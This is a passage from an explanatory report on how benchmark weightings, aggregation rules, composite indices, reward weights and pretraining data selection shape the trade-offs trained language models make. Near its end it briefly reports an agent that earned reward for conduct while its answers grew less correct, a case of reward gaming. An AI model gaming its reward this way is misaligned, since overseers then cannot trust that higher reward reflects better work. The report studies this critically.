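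### Why equal averaging is not neutral

Even with equal weights, how much each test affects the ranking depends on how far apart the candidates are on it. Consider three candidates for a chatbot:

| Candidate | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 97 | **93.5** |
| B | 80 | 98 | 89.0 |
| C | 70 | 99 | 84.5 |

The candidates differ by up to 20 points on the first test and by only 2 on the second, so the first test determines their ranking. If all three refused 98% of harmful requests, the second test would have no influence, whatever its weight. Researchers call a test saturated when nearly all candidates score close to the maximum. Small differences near the maximum can still matter. Here, candidate A helps with three times as many harmful requests as candidate C.

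For a weighted average B of test scores sⱼ with weights wⱼ, a simple formula measures the influence of each test:

influence of test j = wⱼ × Cov(sⱼ, B) / Var(B)

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two scores rise and fall together, and Var is the variance. The tests' influences add up to 100%. Among the 21 top models in the RewardBench 2 results, scores for precise instruction following range from 35.0 to 66.3 and safety scores from 88.1 to 96.9. Each domain has a weight of 16.7%, but instruction following accounts for about 32% of the variation in the final score and safety for about 2%. RewardBench had a similar imbalance. Of its top 20 models, 18 scored above 90 in Chat, while their scores in Chat Hard ranged from 47 to 77.

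If every candidate is safe enough, a developer may reasonably give safety little influence over the choice. The 2% also describes a particular set of models, and a developer's own candidates might differ more on safety than on following instructions. Nobody can therefore determine a goal's influence from the benchmark alone, because that influence changes with the candidates and shrinks as models approach the maximum score.

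An obvious remedy is to divide each test's scores by their standard deviation, so that all tests have the same spread. In the small example, this changes the exchange rate from 1:1 to 10:1, and the three candidates tie. But the rate then depends on which candidates the developer trained, and outliers can distort it. In *Dynaboard*, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) tried combining language models' standardised scores for accuracy, memory use and other measures. T5, a capable model that used a lot of memory, often ranked below a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

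### Means, ranks and win rates

Averaging is only one way to combine test scores. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) say that benchmarks that rank systems by mean score follow "unspoken utilitarian principles". A mean adds up points across tests as a utilitarian adds up welfare across people, so a large gain on one test can make up for losses on several others. Rofin and colleagues instead propose voting rules from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

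Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. They distinguish cardinal benchmarks, which average scores, from ordinal ones, which use only the order of the models on each test. The usual ordinal method, used by the broad language model benchmark HELM, is the win rate, which measures how often a model beats a randomly chosen opponent on a randomly chosen test. Win rates don't depend on the scale of a test, so they avoid the problem of unequal spreads, but a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20.

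They also have a deeper problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system that works from rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks. With at least three tests and three models, no ordinal benchmark that accepts every possible set of rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- No single test dictates the final order.
- If one model beats another on every test, it ranks higher overall.
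- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two, so adding a third model cannot change it.

Win rates violate the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tests compare three models. Four tests rank them 1, 2, 3, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 each win 10 comparisons and model 3 wins 7. A simple majority vote would not help either, because model 1 beats model 2 on six tests, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five. Adding a fourth model that is worse than model 2 on every test changes the first three models' wins to 16, 19 and 9 (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for the first, a slip that does not affect the order). Models 1 and 2 were tied, but the addition puts model 2 ahead.

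The problem is worse for a developer choosing between trade-offs. On a Pareto front with two goals, ranking the candidates on one goal gives the exact reverse of their ranking on the other, so they all have the same win rate. The five candidates in the earlier worked example, which ran from 90 for helpfulness and 60 for refusing harm to 55 and 92, would each win four comparisons. Suppose the developer adds a slightly worse copy of candidate 2, with 85 and 73 instead of 86 and 74. Candidate 2 beats the copy on both goals, while each of the other candidates beats the copy on only one, so candidate 2 now has the highest win rate. Checkpoints from one training run are often near-copies, so a win rate could favour whichever part of the front the developer had explored most.

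A mean of fixed scores does not have this defect, because adding a model does not change the other models' averages. But it is sensitive to the weights. To measure this sensitivity, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct labels in a test with random ones, which moves all scores on that test towards chance. The models stay in the same order on the test but the differences between them shrink, which has the same effect on the average as giving the test a lower weight. They then used an algorithm to search for the combination of label changes that altered the final ranking most.

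For the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six quite different tests, the worst combination of test weights reversed the order of 54% of all pairs among the top 100 models. For GLUE, a set of nine similar language tests, it reversed 11%. In these worst cases, a test could lose 99% of its weight or more. When every test kept at least half its weight, the Open LLM Leaderboard still had 13% of pairs reversed.

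Across the seven cardinal benchmarks and three reference ones, the share of reversed pairs rose closely with the disagreement between tests (r = 0.96). The reference benchmarks include one with identical tests and one with random scores, which probably strengthens the correlation, but one would expect a link anyway because the weights matter little unless the tests disagree. Tests of conflicting goals are bound to disagree, so the weights will matter a great deal in a benchmark that covers those goals well.

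Arrow's theorem assumes that tests could rank the models in any order, so its impossibility result can be avoided if some orders are ruled out. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for patterns that do this, and finds one in HELM's results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The rankings there are single-peaked, which means that the models can be lined up so that each test ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority voting on such rankings does not produce cycles. The candidates on a front with two goals often have this structure, since they line up from most helpful to most cautious. With an odd number of tests, majority voting would then pick the model that the middle test ranks highest. This rule is workable, but which test is in the middle depends on how many tests are on each side.

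### How strongly benchmarks disagree

A benchmark's make-up matters more when its tests rank real models differently. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 open models. They used Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed on about one pair in four. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks of the same skill, averaging 0.55 within maths and 0.54 within language understanding.

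The researchers suspected that some models had seen more training data resembling a given test, so they fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training set before testing it. The average tau rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks disagreed, on average, about the order of one pair of models in eight. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and a single underlying factor then explained 86% of the variation in scores.

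This result supports the use of one general ranking, because it suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from models' unequal preparation. It applies less well to conflicts between goals, because all 24 benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning and none tests refusals, honesty or brevity. The method also measures how good a model could become after further training, while a developer choosing a release needs to know how each candidate behaves now.

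When two reward-model benchmarks agree over a wide range of quality, that is weak evidence that they agree about good candidates, which are the ones a developer has to choose between. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their reward models on several benchmarks. RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97 with the original RewardBench and 0.89 with a set of human preferences from the PPE benchmark. But the 17 included three models deliberately made bad by training on reversed preferences, which score badly on any benchmark. Among the nine strong models built on the same model family as the chatbot they trained, the correlation with the original RewardBench is still about 0.90, but the correlation with the human preferences is only about 0.42, although nine models is a small sample.

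*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse chatbots after training. Malik and colleagues found little effect either way when they trained a chatbot with each of the nine strong models. The models' RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but the chatbots' averages over nine tests all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. A developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score may therefore gain less than expected. The nine chatbots may still have behaved differently, because similar averages can hide differences in balance.

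### What a current composite index counts

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a widely used summary of how good language models are. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights for version 5.0.1:

| Category (25% each) | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, office workflows (5%); GDP.pdf, questions on long documents (5%) |
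| Coding | FrontierCode, changes to open-source projects (15%); Terminal-Bench, tasks on a command line (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific tasks on a command line (15%); CritPt, hard problems with checkable answers (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge (15%); HLE-Diamond, knowledge and reasoning (10%) |

Publishing the weights makes the priorities easy to examine. Command-line work appears in two categories and makes up 25% of the index. CritPt has 40 problems and AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, and one CritPt problem has as much weight as 50 of those questions. The total doesn't show how a model scored in each category. Raschka's public gallery of model results lists Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, which average to 26.0. A model with 26 in every category would have the same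 total but suit different users.

The scale of a score can act as a second, less visible weight. AA-Briefcase, which has an official weight of 15% in the index, uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that derives ratings from wins and losses. Artificial Analysis converts these ratings by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 5 points to the test score and 0.75 to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect on the index to 1.5 points without changing the official weight.

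The index sets an explicit exchange rate between two goals measured by AA-Omniscience, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. A model hallucinates when it states something false instead of admitting ignorance. With these weights, a model can gain one point of accuracy and hallucinate two points more often without any change in its index score.

No part of the index measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, needlessly refuses harmless ones or flatters its users. The nearest thing to a safety test is AutomationBench-AA, where an agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a guardrail by doing something the task forbids. Breaking a guardrail therefore scores no worse than not attempting the task. An agent that ruined 2% of tasks it would otherwise have completed would lose 0.1 points on the index. Helping with a harmful request does not lower a model's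 score. Needless refusals might lower it slightly, because Artificial Analysis notes that questions blocked by a provider's filters can do so, though it considers the effect immaterial.

An index of intelligence does not need to measure safety, and its publisher does not present it as a rule for choosing what to release. This becomes a problem if a developer uses it that way or feels pressure to rise in the ranking. Artificial Analysis tests speech, vision and languages other than English separately. When it announced an earlier version in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) also described separate figures for cost and time per task. Readers can consider these results, but the headline number does not include them.

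Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, had criticised leaderboards for such omissions. In economics, utility is the benefit a consumer gets from a good. Users of a language model benefit from accuracy, speed, small size, fairness and robustness, but a typical leaderboard rewards only accuracy, and only when a gain improves a model's rank. In their example, a simple model reaches 81% accuracy and the best one 92%. Many users might want a light model with 85%, but researchers have little reason to build it because it would not top the leaderboard. They add that cheaper models were still built because their lower cost was valuable in practice. A benchmark's weights are therefore only one influence on what developers build.

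### User-set weights and the case for a fixed score

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no ranking can satisfy everyone, because users want different things. They recommend that leaderboards publish all the relevant measurements and let users set their own weights. The following year, Ma and colleagues, including Ethayarajh, built such a system, called Dynaboard. It measures performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and re-ranks the models whenever a user changes the weights.

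The benchmark still needs default weights, and here the designers explained their reasoning. Performance has half the weight and the other four measures share the rest. The designers argue that equal weights would favour "degenerate models" that are fast and small but useless. To add gigabytes to percentage points, they also estimate an exchange rate from the models themselves. They sort the models by performance, divide the difference in, say, memory between each model and the next by their difference in performance, and average the results. If models on average use 0.5 gigabytes more memory for each extra point of performance, a gigabyte saved is worth two points.

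This replaces an arbitrary rate with one based on data, but the data reflect the trade-offs model makers have made, which may differ from those users want. The rate also changes as models are added, and it can become very high when two neighbouring models perform almost equally well. With the same default weights, the four other measures add about 33 points to DeBERTa's score for judging the sentiment of a text, but only about 4 to its score for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model's fairness and robustness are similar on both tasks, and most of the gap comes from the conversion rates. Ma and colleagues call the rates a starting point for users to adjust, and warn against comparing scores across tasks.

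Custom weights can change the ranking considerably. When Ma and colleagues moved some of the weight for sentiment analysis to speed and memory, FastText, a small and very fast model, replaced T5 in third place despite being 20 points less accurate. That ranking may be right for an engineer working with a tiny device.

Flexible weights are much less useful for comparing developers. Any candidate on an outward-bulging stretch of the Pareto front scores highest under some set of weights, so a developer who can choose the weights after seeing the results can often pick ones that rank its own model first. A fixed composite removes that freedom and lets outsiders follow progress over time and compare models they cannot test themselves. Artificial Analysis runs all models under the same conditions and concedes that its index "may not apply directly to every use case", but is confident that the index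 is the most useful summary available.

The advantage lasts only while the composite stays fixed, and its publishers have to change it when it saturates. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 in August, two months after version 4.1, and reported that the rankings remained largely the same. Version 5.0.1 has since replaced version 4.1.1. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

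As a compromise, Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* also describes separate indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each has fixed weights based on how often real tasks in that field require each ability. AA-Briefcase makes up 30% of the finance index, twice its share of the general one. Because the justification for the weights is stated, people can dispute it. But frequency is a poor guide to the importance of rare events. Very few requests to a chatbot are dangerous, so an index weighted by frequency alone would give almost no credit for refusing them.

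## Choosing reward weights and data mixtures by benchmark

A benchmark's weights affect a model when a developer uses the benchmark's scores to make training decisions, such as how to combine several rewards into one and which text to train on. Developers have published enough detail about both decisions to trace how benchmark scores influenced a trained model.

### How NVIDIA found its reward weights

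A well-documented case dates from 2024, when the chip maker NVIDIA released a set of human ratings and several models trained on it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, worked with about 1,000 annotators in the United States, who rated chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- helpfulness
- correctness
- coherence, meaning consistent and clear expression
- complexity, the intellectual depth needed to write the answer
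- verbosity, the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asked for

At least three people rated each answer, and 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts remained after quality checks.

Wang and colleagues then trained two reward models, one based on Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and one on NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 with 340 billion. These models gave each answer five numbers, a predicted rating for each attribute, while an ordinary reward model gives only one. RewardBench compares single scores, so Wang and colleagues combined the five ratings in a weighted sum. They searched in steps of 0.01 for the weights with the highest RewardBench score. They left out the older preference sets, so the other four sections counted equally.

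| Attribute | Weight for the 340B model | Weight for the 70B model | Weight when training chatbots with the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0 |

This search needed no further training. Once a reward model had predicted its five ratings for every answer in RewardBench, testing another weighting only required recomputing the weighted sums. A developer can therefore test millions of weightings, whereas Lee and colleagues needed a separate training run for each of their eleven.

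For the 70B model, one extra point of verbosity cancels half a point of correctness (0.40 / 0.80). The negative weight on verbosity means, roughly, that when two RewardBench answers had similar ratings on everything else, the better one tended to be less wordy. The penalty reflects which pairs RewardBench's designers had collected, so nobody at NVIDIA had to decide how much users dislike long answers.

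Other developers can inherit these trade-offs. NVIDIA recommends the 340B model's reward weights to anyone who wants a single score from it, and its description of *Llama3 70B SteerLM RM* gives the same advice for that smaller model. NVIDIA offers the 340B model for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, so a developer who uses it with the recommended weights trains a new model on trade-offs set using RewardBench.

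### A benchmark that barely distinguished the weightings

The precision of the weights is misleading. For the 340B model, searching in steps of 0.1 lowered the score by only 0.1%, and searching only whole numbers lowered it by 0.2%. Using helpfulness alone, with the other four attributes set to zero, lowered it by 1.0%. Because the score averages four sections of different sizes, a difference of 0.1 points corresponds to about two pairs in the Chat Hard section or three in Safety.

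Changing the weights affects the RewardBench score only when it reverses the order of a pair of responses. The attributes also overlap heavily. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in the human ratings, so moving weight from one to the other reverses very few pairs.

The two sets of weights therefore differ more than the benchmark can justify. A point of correctness counts as much as 2.5 points of helpfulness for the 340B model but 1.2 for the 70B model, although Wang and colleagues trained both on the same ratings and tuned both on the same benchmark. The weights for the 70B model are also all multiples of 0.05. A search in steps of 0.01 would produce this by chance about once in 3,000 times, so Wang and colleagues probably rounded them.

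RewardBench ruled out bad weightings, such as a large bonus for wordiness, but left a wide range that scored almost equally well. Within that range, the step size of the search and a handful of response pairs determined the trade-off between values, which neither NVIDIA nor RewardBench's designers had chosen in any meaningful sense. This complicates the thesis that a benchmark's make-up determines the trade-off.

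The search used RewardBench as validation data, and the headline result, a score of 92.0 and first place on the leaderboard, came from the same benchmark. The reuse made little difference here, because with helpfulness alone the 340B model would have scored about 91, still ahead of the next best model in the comparison at 90.8.

A reward weighting can matter in training even if it hardly affects a benchmark score. In RewardBench's pairs, the more helpful answer is usually also more correct, so the ratio between the weights on those two qualities makes little difference. The ratio matters much more once a chatbot in training produces answers that are better on one quality but worse on the other, such as a pleasing answer with an error in it.

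### From the reward model to the chatbots

To train chatbots, Wang and colleagues used a shorter formula:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose it because it best separated better from worse answers to RewardBench's prompts. Leaving out complexity and verbosity can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose two answers get the same ratings, except that the second is rated 0.4 higher for correctness and 2 higher for verbosity. The second answer scores 0.48 lower than the first with all five weights, but 0.32 higher with the shorter formula, because verbosity no longer lowers the score.

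However, PPO training with this reward did not make the chatbots wordier. Their answers on MT-Bench averaged 1,497 characters, compared with 1,514 before training. MT-Bench is a set of questions with follow-ups, and another language model grades the answers out of 10.

Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench as the validation benchmark for choosing checkpoints. In the PPO run, they evaluated a checkpoint every 4 steps over 64 steps, for 16 candidates in total. They searched over five step sizes and five strengths of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

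The table compares the starting model with four trained from it or on the same data. Iterative DPO adds a round in which the reward model picks the best and worst of ten new answers. SteerLM 2.0 trains a chatbot to produce answers with requested ratings. Wang and colleagues requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only 2 for complexity and verbosity, because this gave better answers than requesting 4 for all five. TruthfulQA tests whether a model picks true statements over common falsehoods. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are further tests of helpfulness.

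| Chatbot | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.6025 | 32.87 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.6321 | 30.70 | 41.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | **0.6328** | 29.17 | **42.5** |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.5629 | **33.17** | 39.9 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | **8.28** | 0.5913 | 29.93 | 39.1 |

A developer who ranked these five by MT-Bench would keep SteerLM 2.0, which scores below the starting model on the other three tests. PPO scores highest on AlpacaEval, and iterative DPO scores highest on Arena-Hard and TruthfulQA. The gaps on Arena-Hard are close to its margin of error, but those on TruthfulQA are large.

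PPO raised the MT-Bench score from 7.96 to 8.13 while TruthfulQA fell from 0.6025 to 0.5629, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model got worse at multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses, because they are rare among the HelpSteer2 prompts. They add that earlier work found a similar fall.

Because checkpoints were chosen by MT-Bench, PPO's loss on TruthfulQA had no influence on which checkpoint was selected. This selection method alone does not explain the loss, since the two DPO models gained on TruthfulQA. With both tests on a scale of 0 to 100, PPO gained 1.7 points on MT-Bench and lost 4.0 on TruthfulQA. A score combining the two tests would rank PPO above the starting model only if MT-Bench had more than 70% of the weight.

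### Reward weights in more recent work

Researchers still tune reward weights on validation data, usually with far fewer candidates. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing the better of two answers. It can consult a checklist of criteria written by another model, but must judge whether the checklist is helpful or misleading. In training, it received +1 or −1 for each of three things: choosing the right answer, judging the checklist correctly and keeping to the required output format.

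Kawabata and Sugawara fixed the format weight at 0.1 and tried four ways of dividing the remaining 0.9. They chose 0.6 for the choice of answer and 0.3 for the checklist, based on performance on 500 held-out examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data. Unlike the HelpSteer2 search, theirs did not use the benchmarks on which they reported results. With only 500 examples, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so neighbouring weightings may be hard to tell apart.

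Judging a checklist well is only a means to choosing the better answer, so these weights do not express a compromise between values. Format is also only a means. In a baseline without checklists, its best weight was 0.2 with one underlying model and 0.1 with another, a difference due to the models rather than to how much anyone cares about format.

In other cases the weights affect what users get. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) concerns a system that answers questions in the user's language from documents in English. Its reward has one term for using the right language and two for answering from the evidence. The researchers started with equal weights, compared 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for the language term on a development set, and settled on 0.5. They wanted to keep the language term from dominating early training, because that could make the model use the evidence less. The language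 term also includes a penalty for long answers, so halving its weight halved that penalty too.

Unstable training can also limit how much weight a developer can give to safety. In *TherapyGym* (2026), the reward for a therapy chatbot combined nine equally weighted clinical skills and subtracted a penalty for unsafe responses. The researchers tried penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. Without a penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. With 0.2 or 1.0, the total reward often became negative early on and training became unstable. They kept 0.1, a choice that depended at least as much on the training algorithm as on how bad a violation is. Two further skills, including guided discovery (using questions to help patients reach their own conclusions), got no weight because agreement between raters was low.

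Researchers sometimes justify a reward weight by both their priorities and its measured performance. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a reward for summaries that cover the right topics at the right length. It doubles the weight on topics "to reflect domain-specific priorities", but the researchers chose the factor of 2 by performance on a development set. They would presumably have used a factor of 1 if it had scored higher, whatever the priorities were.

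Giving a goal more weight does not always improve it. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two language models to turn written descriptions into diagrams of business processes. They measured whether a diagram followed the rules of the notation, was easy for people to read and matched the description. They compared equal weights with three weightings that each gave one of these goals 60% and the other two 20% each. Equal weights did better than all three. Emphasising a goal failed to improve it and could make a model collapse into a narrow range of poor diagrams.

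A developer who cares mainly about one goal, such as readable diagrams, may still do best by training with equal weights, as with Autor and colleagues' X-ray networks.

A weighted sum can also let a model gain reward while its answers get worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward included a point for a correct answer and smaller amounts for good conduct, such as relying on retrieved evidence and avoiding redundant steps. The agent earned the points for conduct whether or not its answer was correct, and conduct was often easier to improve than correctness. No choice of validation benchmark can remove this weakness, but one that tests correctness could reveal it where one that tests only conduct would not.

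### Choosing pretraining text to match benchmarks

Pretraining has no separate rewards to weigh, but developers still have to decide which documents to use. Apple's paper *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) begins with the claim that "every data selection method inherently has a target". Whether a mathematical proof is better training text than a poem depends on what the model is for. Researchers build a filter, train a model on the text that passes it, look at the benchmark scores and adjust the filter. After enough rounds, the filter favours text that helps with those benchmarks, even if its designers call it a quality filter.

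For example, the filter behind DCLM-Baseline, a widely used collection of web text, is a classifier that prefers documents resembling explanations from a Reddit forum or a set of instructions with answers. Its developers chose these two sources after testing various candidates against benchmarks.

The Apple researchers made the target explicit with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). It has three steps:

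1. Convert benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that a computer can measure how similar they are in content.
2. Let each benchmark question rank the sampled documents by similarity, and score a document by the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a small, fast classifier to predict which documents rank in the top tenth, apply it to the whole collection and keep the highest-scoring text.

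The researchers took the same number of questions from each benchmark so that the larger ones would not dominate. They used only questions that the benchmark designers had set aside for training, so the test questions did not guide the selection.

They then trained more than 500 models of different sizes. When BETR targeted ten standard tests of knowledge, language and common sense, called the core tests, a model needed 2.1 times less computation to reach the same average score as one trained on DCLM-Baseline. Scores improved on nine of the ten tests. Compared with training on unfiltered text, BETR needed 4.7 times less computation.

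The choice of training text can precisely steer which test a model does well on. With text matched to HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, the model scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but 28.7% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With text matched to MMLU, it scored 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag. Targeting all ten tests together gave 59.9% on HellaSwag and 48.9% on MMLU, close to the best result on both.

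### What the gains cost elsewhere

The Apple researchers also made a second selection of text that targeted 39 other benchmarks, and compared 7-billion-parameter models on both sets of tests. The last column of the table gives all 49 tests equal weight, on the assumption that the published figures are plain averages.

| Training text | 10 core tests | 39 other tests | All 49 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
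| Matched to the core tests | **66.5** | 44.2 | 48.8 |
| Matched to the other tests | 65.0 | **46.4** | **50.2** |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

Choosing training text to match the ten core tests raised scores on those tests by 1.7 points over DCLM-Baseline and lowered scores on the other 39 by 2.1 points. A developer who validated only on the core tests would see just the gain. For this text to rank above text matched to the other 39, the core tests would need about 60% of the weight in the selection score.

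The table also supports targeting a broad set of benchmarks. The model trained on text matched to the 39 other tests did about as well as DCLM-Baseline on the core tests, even though those tests played no part in selecting its text. In further experiments, scores on the core tests hardly changed as the number of targeted benchmarks rose from one to five, then improved steadily as the researchers added more. Validating on many different tests therefore seems to sacrifice little performance on any one of them. The 39 tests came from the suite that DCLM's developers assembled, so DCLM-Baseline had probably already benefited from some of them, and comparing against it may exaggerate the loss from targeting the core tests.

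The influence of the target may also shrink as models grow. For models trained with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, keeping only the top 3% of the text gave the best results, but at 10²³ operations the best share was about 30%. The researchers fitted a formula to this trend:

best share of text to keep, in per cent = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, beyond which filtering would no longer help. That is far outside the range of the experiments, and the researchers warn that a different curve may fit better at that scale. They also assumed an unlimited supply of text, covered only English and did not check whether the effects survive later stages of training.

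Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) had earlier found similar losses with a different method. In *DSDM*, they estimated how much training on each piece of web text would change a model's performance on chosen target tasks, then kept the most useful pieces. When they targeted only LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the resulting model answered questions about world knowledge less accurately than one trained on randomly chosen text.

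Targeting LAMBADA together with a reading test and a set of quiz questions avoided most of the damage. The larger models Engstrom and colleagues trained on this selection scored an average of 6.0 points higher in reading comprehension and 4.6 points higher in world knowledge than models trained on randomly chosen text. They scored 0.4 points lower in common sense and 0.6 points lower in language understanding, the category that includes LAMBADA, but losses that small could be noise.

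They also tested filters that pick text resembling "high-quality" sources such as Wikipedia and books. None did better than random selection on average, and one lowered the score on a bracket-matching test from 13.5% to 1.0%. So a filter with no stated target can also worsen performance on some tasks, and its designers may not notice unless they test for it.

Reading the selected text would not reveal the target either. Engstrom and colleagues' method rated an advertisement for leather sofas among the most useful texts for the reading test, which is based on Wikipedia articles. Anyone who wants to know which goals a training set favours has to ask which tests its makers used to select it.

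### Searching for a data mixture

Developers more often adjust the shares of whole sources, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. A small example shows how the make-up of a test suite carries over into these shares. Suppose that a share c of the training text is code, that the score on coding tests is 20 + 60√c and that the score on knowledge tests is 60 − 40c. If coding tests have a weight of w in the average, the best share satisfies

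√c = 0.75 × w / (1 − w)

With one coding test and three knowledge tests, w is 0.25 and the best share of code in the training data is 6%. If the developer drops one of the knowledge tests, perhaps because every model now does well on it, w rises to one third and the best share more than doubles, to 14%.

In real searches, the developer does not know these formulas, and finding them by training full-sized models would take too much compute. For instance, Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models, each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Poolside added AutoMixer, a tool for choosing the mixture automatically, between the first model and the second. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), automated methods rely on proxies, which are small models that take little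 compute to train. The inner loop of the search trains a proxy instead of the model that the developer wants to release.

Olmo 3 is one of the open models Lambert worked on, and *Olmo 3* (2025) explains how its developers chose the data mixture. They trained many models with 30 million parameters on different mixtures, scored each on a suite of tests called Base Easy, and used the results to work out the best mixture. Base Easy is the validation benchmark for the mixture, so its tests influence the data used to train the full-sized model.

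Data sources change during a project, and repeating the whole search each time takes a lot of compute. The Olmo 3 team finished preparing its text from PDF files much later than its other sources, so it updated the existing mixture and searched only some of the possible combinations. In the largest comparison in *Olmix* (2026), searching from scratch at every stage took 832 proxy runs, while reusing earlier results took 268. Reuse keeps part of the old mixture, however, so a test that influenced an early search can still affect the data after the developer has stopped using that test.

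Searches are also starting to require less computation. RegMix (2024) used 512 proxy models, and CLIMB (2025) used 64. *FastMix* (2026) describes a method that needs only one, because it adjusts the mixture by gradient descent while the proxy trains. It finds a mixture in 1.3 hours of processor time. For pretraining, the method measures success by how well the proxy predicts one collection of web text, which the researchers consider representative and diverse. Any benefits of a data source that do not improve this prediction do not affect the search.

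When searching over mixtures takes little compute, developers also rely less on their own judgement about which ones to try, and that judgement can take account of goals that no test measures.

Small proxies also limit which goals a search can include. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that researchers had validated automated searches only on simple general abilities. For harder tasks such as maths and code, very small models tend to give inaccurate results because they have not trained enough to show a difference. Refusing harmful requests or admitting ignorance is probably even harder to measure at that size, since a model with 30 million parameters can barely hold a conversation. A developer who wants the mixture to serve those goals needs larger proxies or must set some shares by hand.

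## Schedulers and automatic weighting

Instead of searching for fixed reward weights or data shares, a developer can use a scheduler, which sets the weights during a single training run. *DVAO* (2026) describes one that adapts to several rewards "without manual tuning". Every scheduler's rule contains a definition of balance, and different definitions can lead to opposite weights. This choice is easy to miss because the rule uses only numbers that training already produces, such as losses or rewards. Most schedulers also have settings, and developers usually choose both the scheduler and its settings by comparing test results.

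### Rules that equalise losses

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on an objective, and training tries to lower it. One scheduler, IMTL-L, keeps all the weighted losses the same size. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, give its rule. For each loss Lᵢ it learns a scale sᵢ alongside the model by minimising

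Σ (e^sᵢ × Lᵢ − sᵢ)

For a given loss, the best scale makes the weight e^sᵢ equal to 1/Lᵢ, so every weighted loss equals 1. Putting these weights back into the formula leaves the sum of the logarithms of the losses, plus a constant. As long as the scales keep up with the losses, IMTL-L therefore minimises the product of the losses. This single objective has its own exchange rate, under which cutting one loss from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as cutting another from 2 to 1.

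### Rules that adjust conflicting gradients

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that loss fastest, so training steps the opposite way. Two gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart. Following one of them then makes the other loss worse. A method called PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them:

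g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂
g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁

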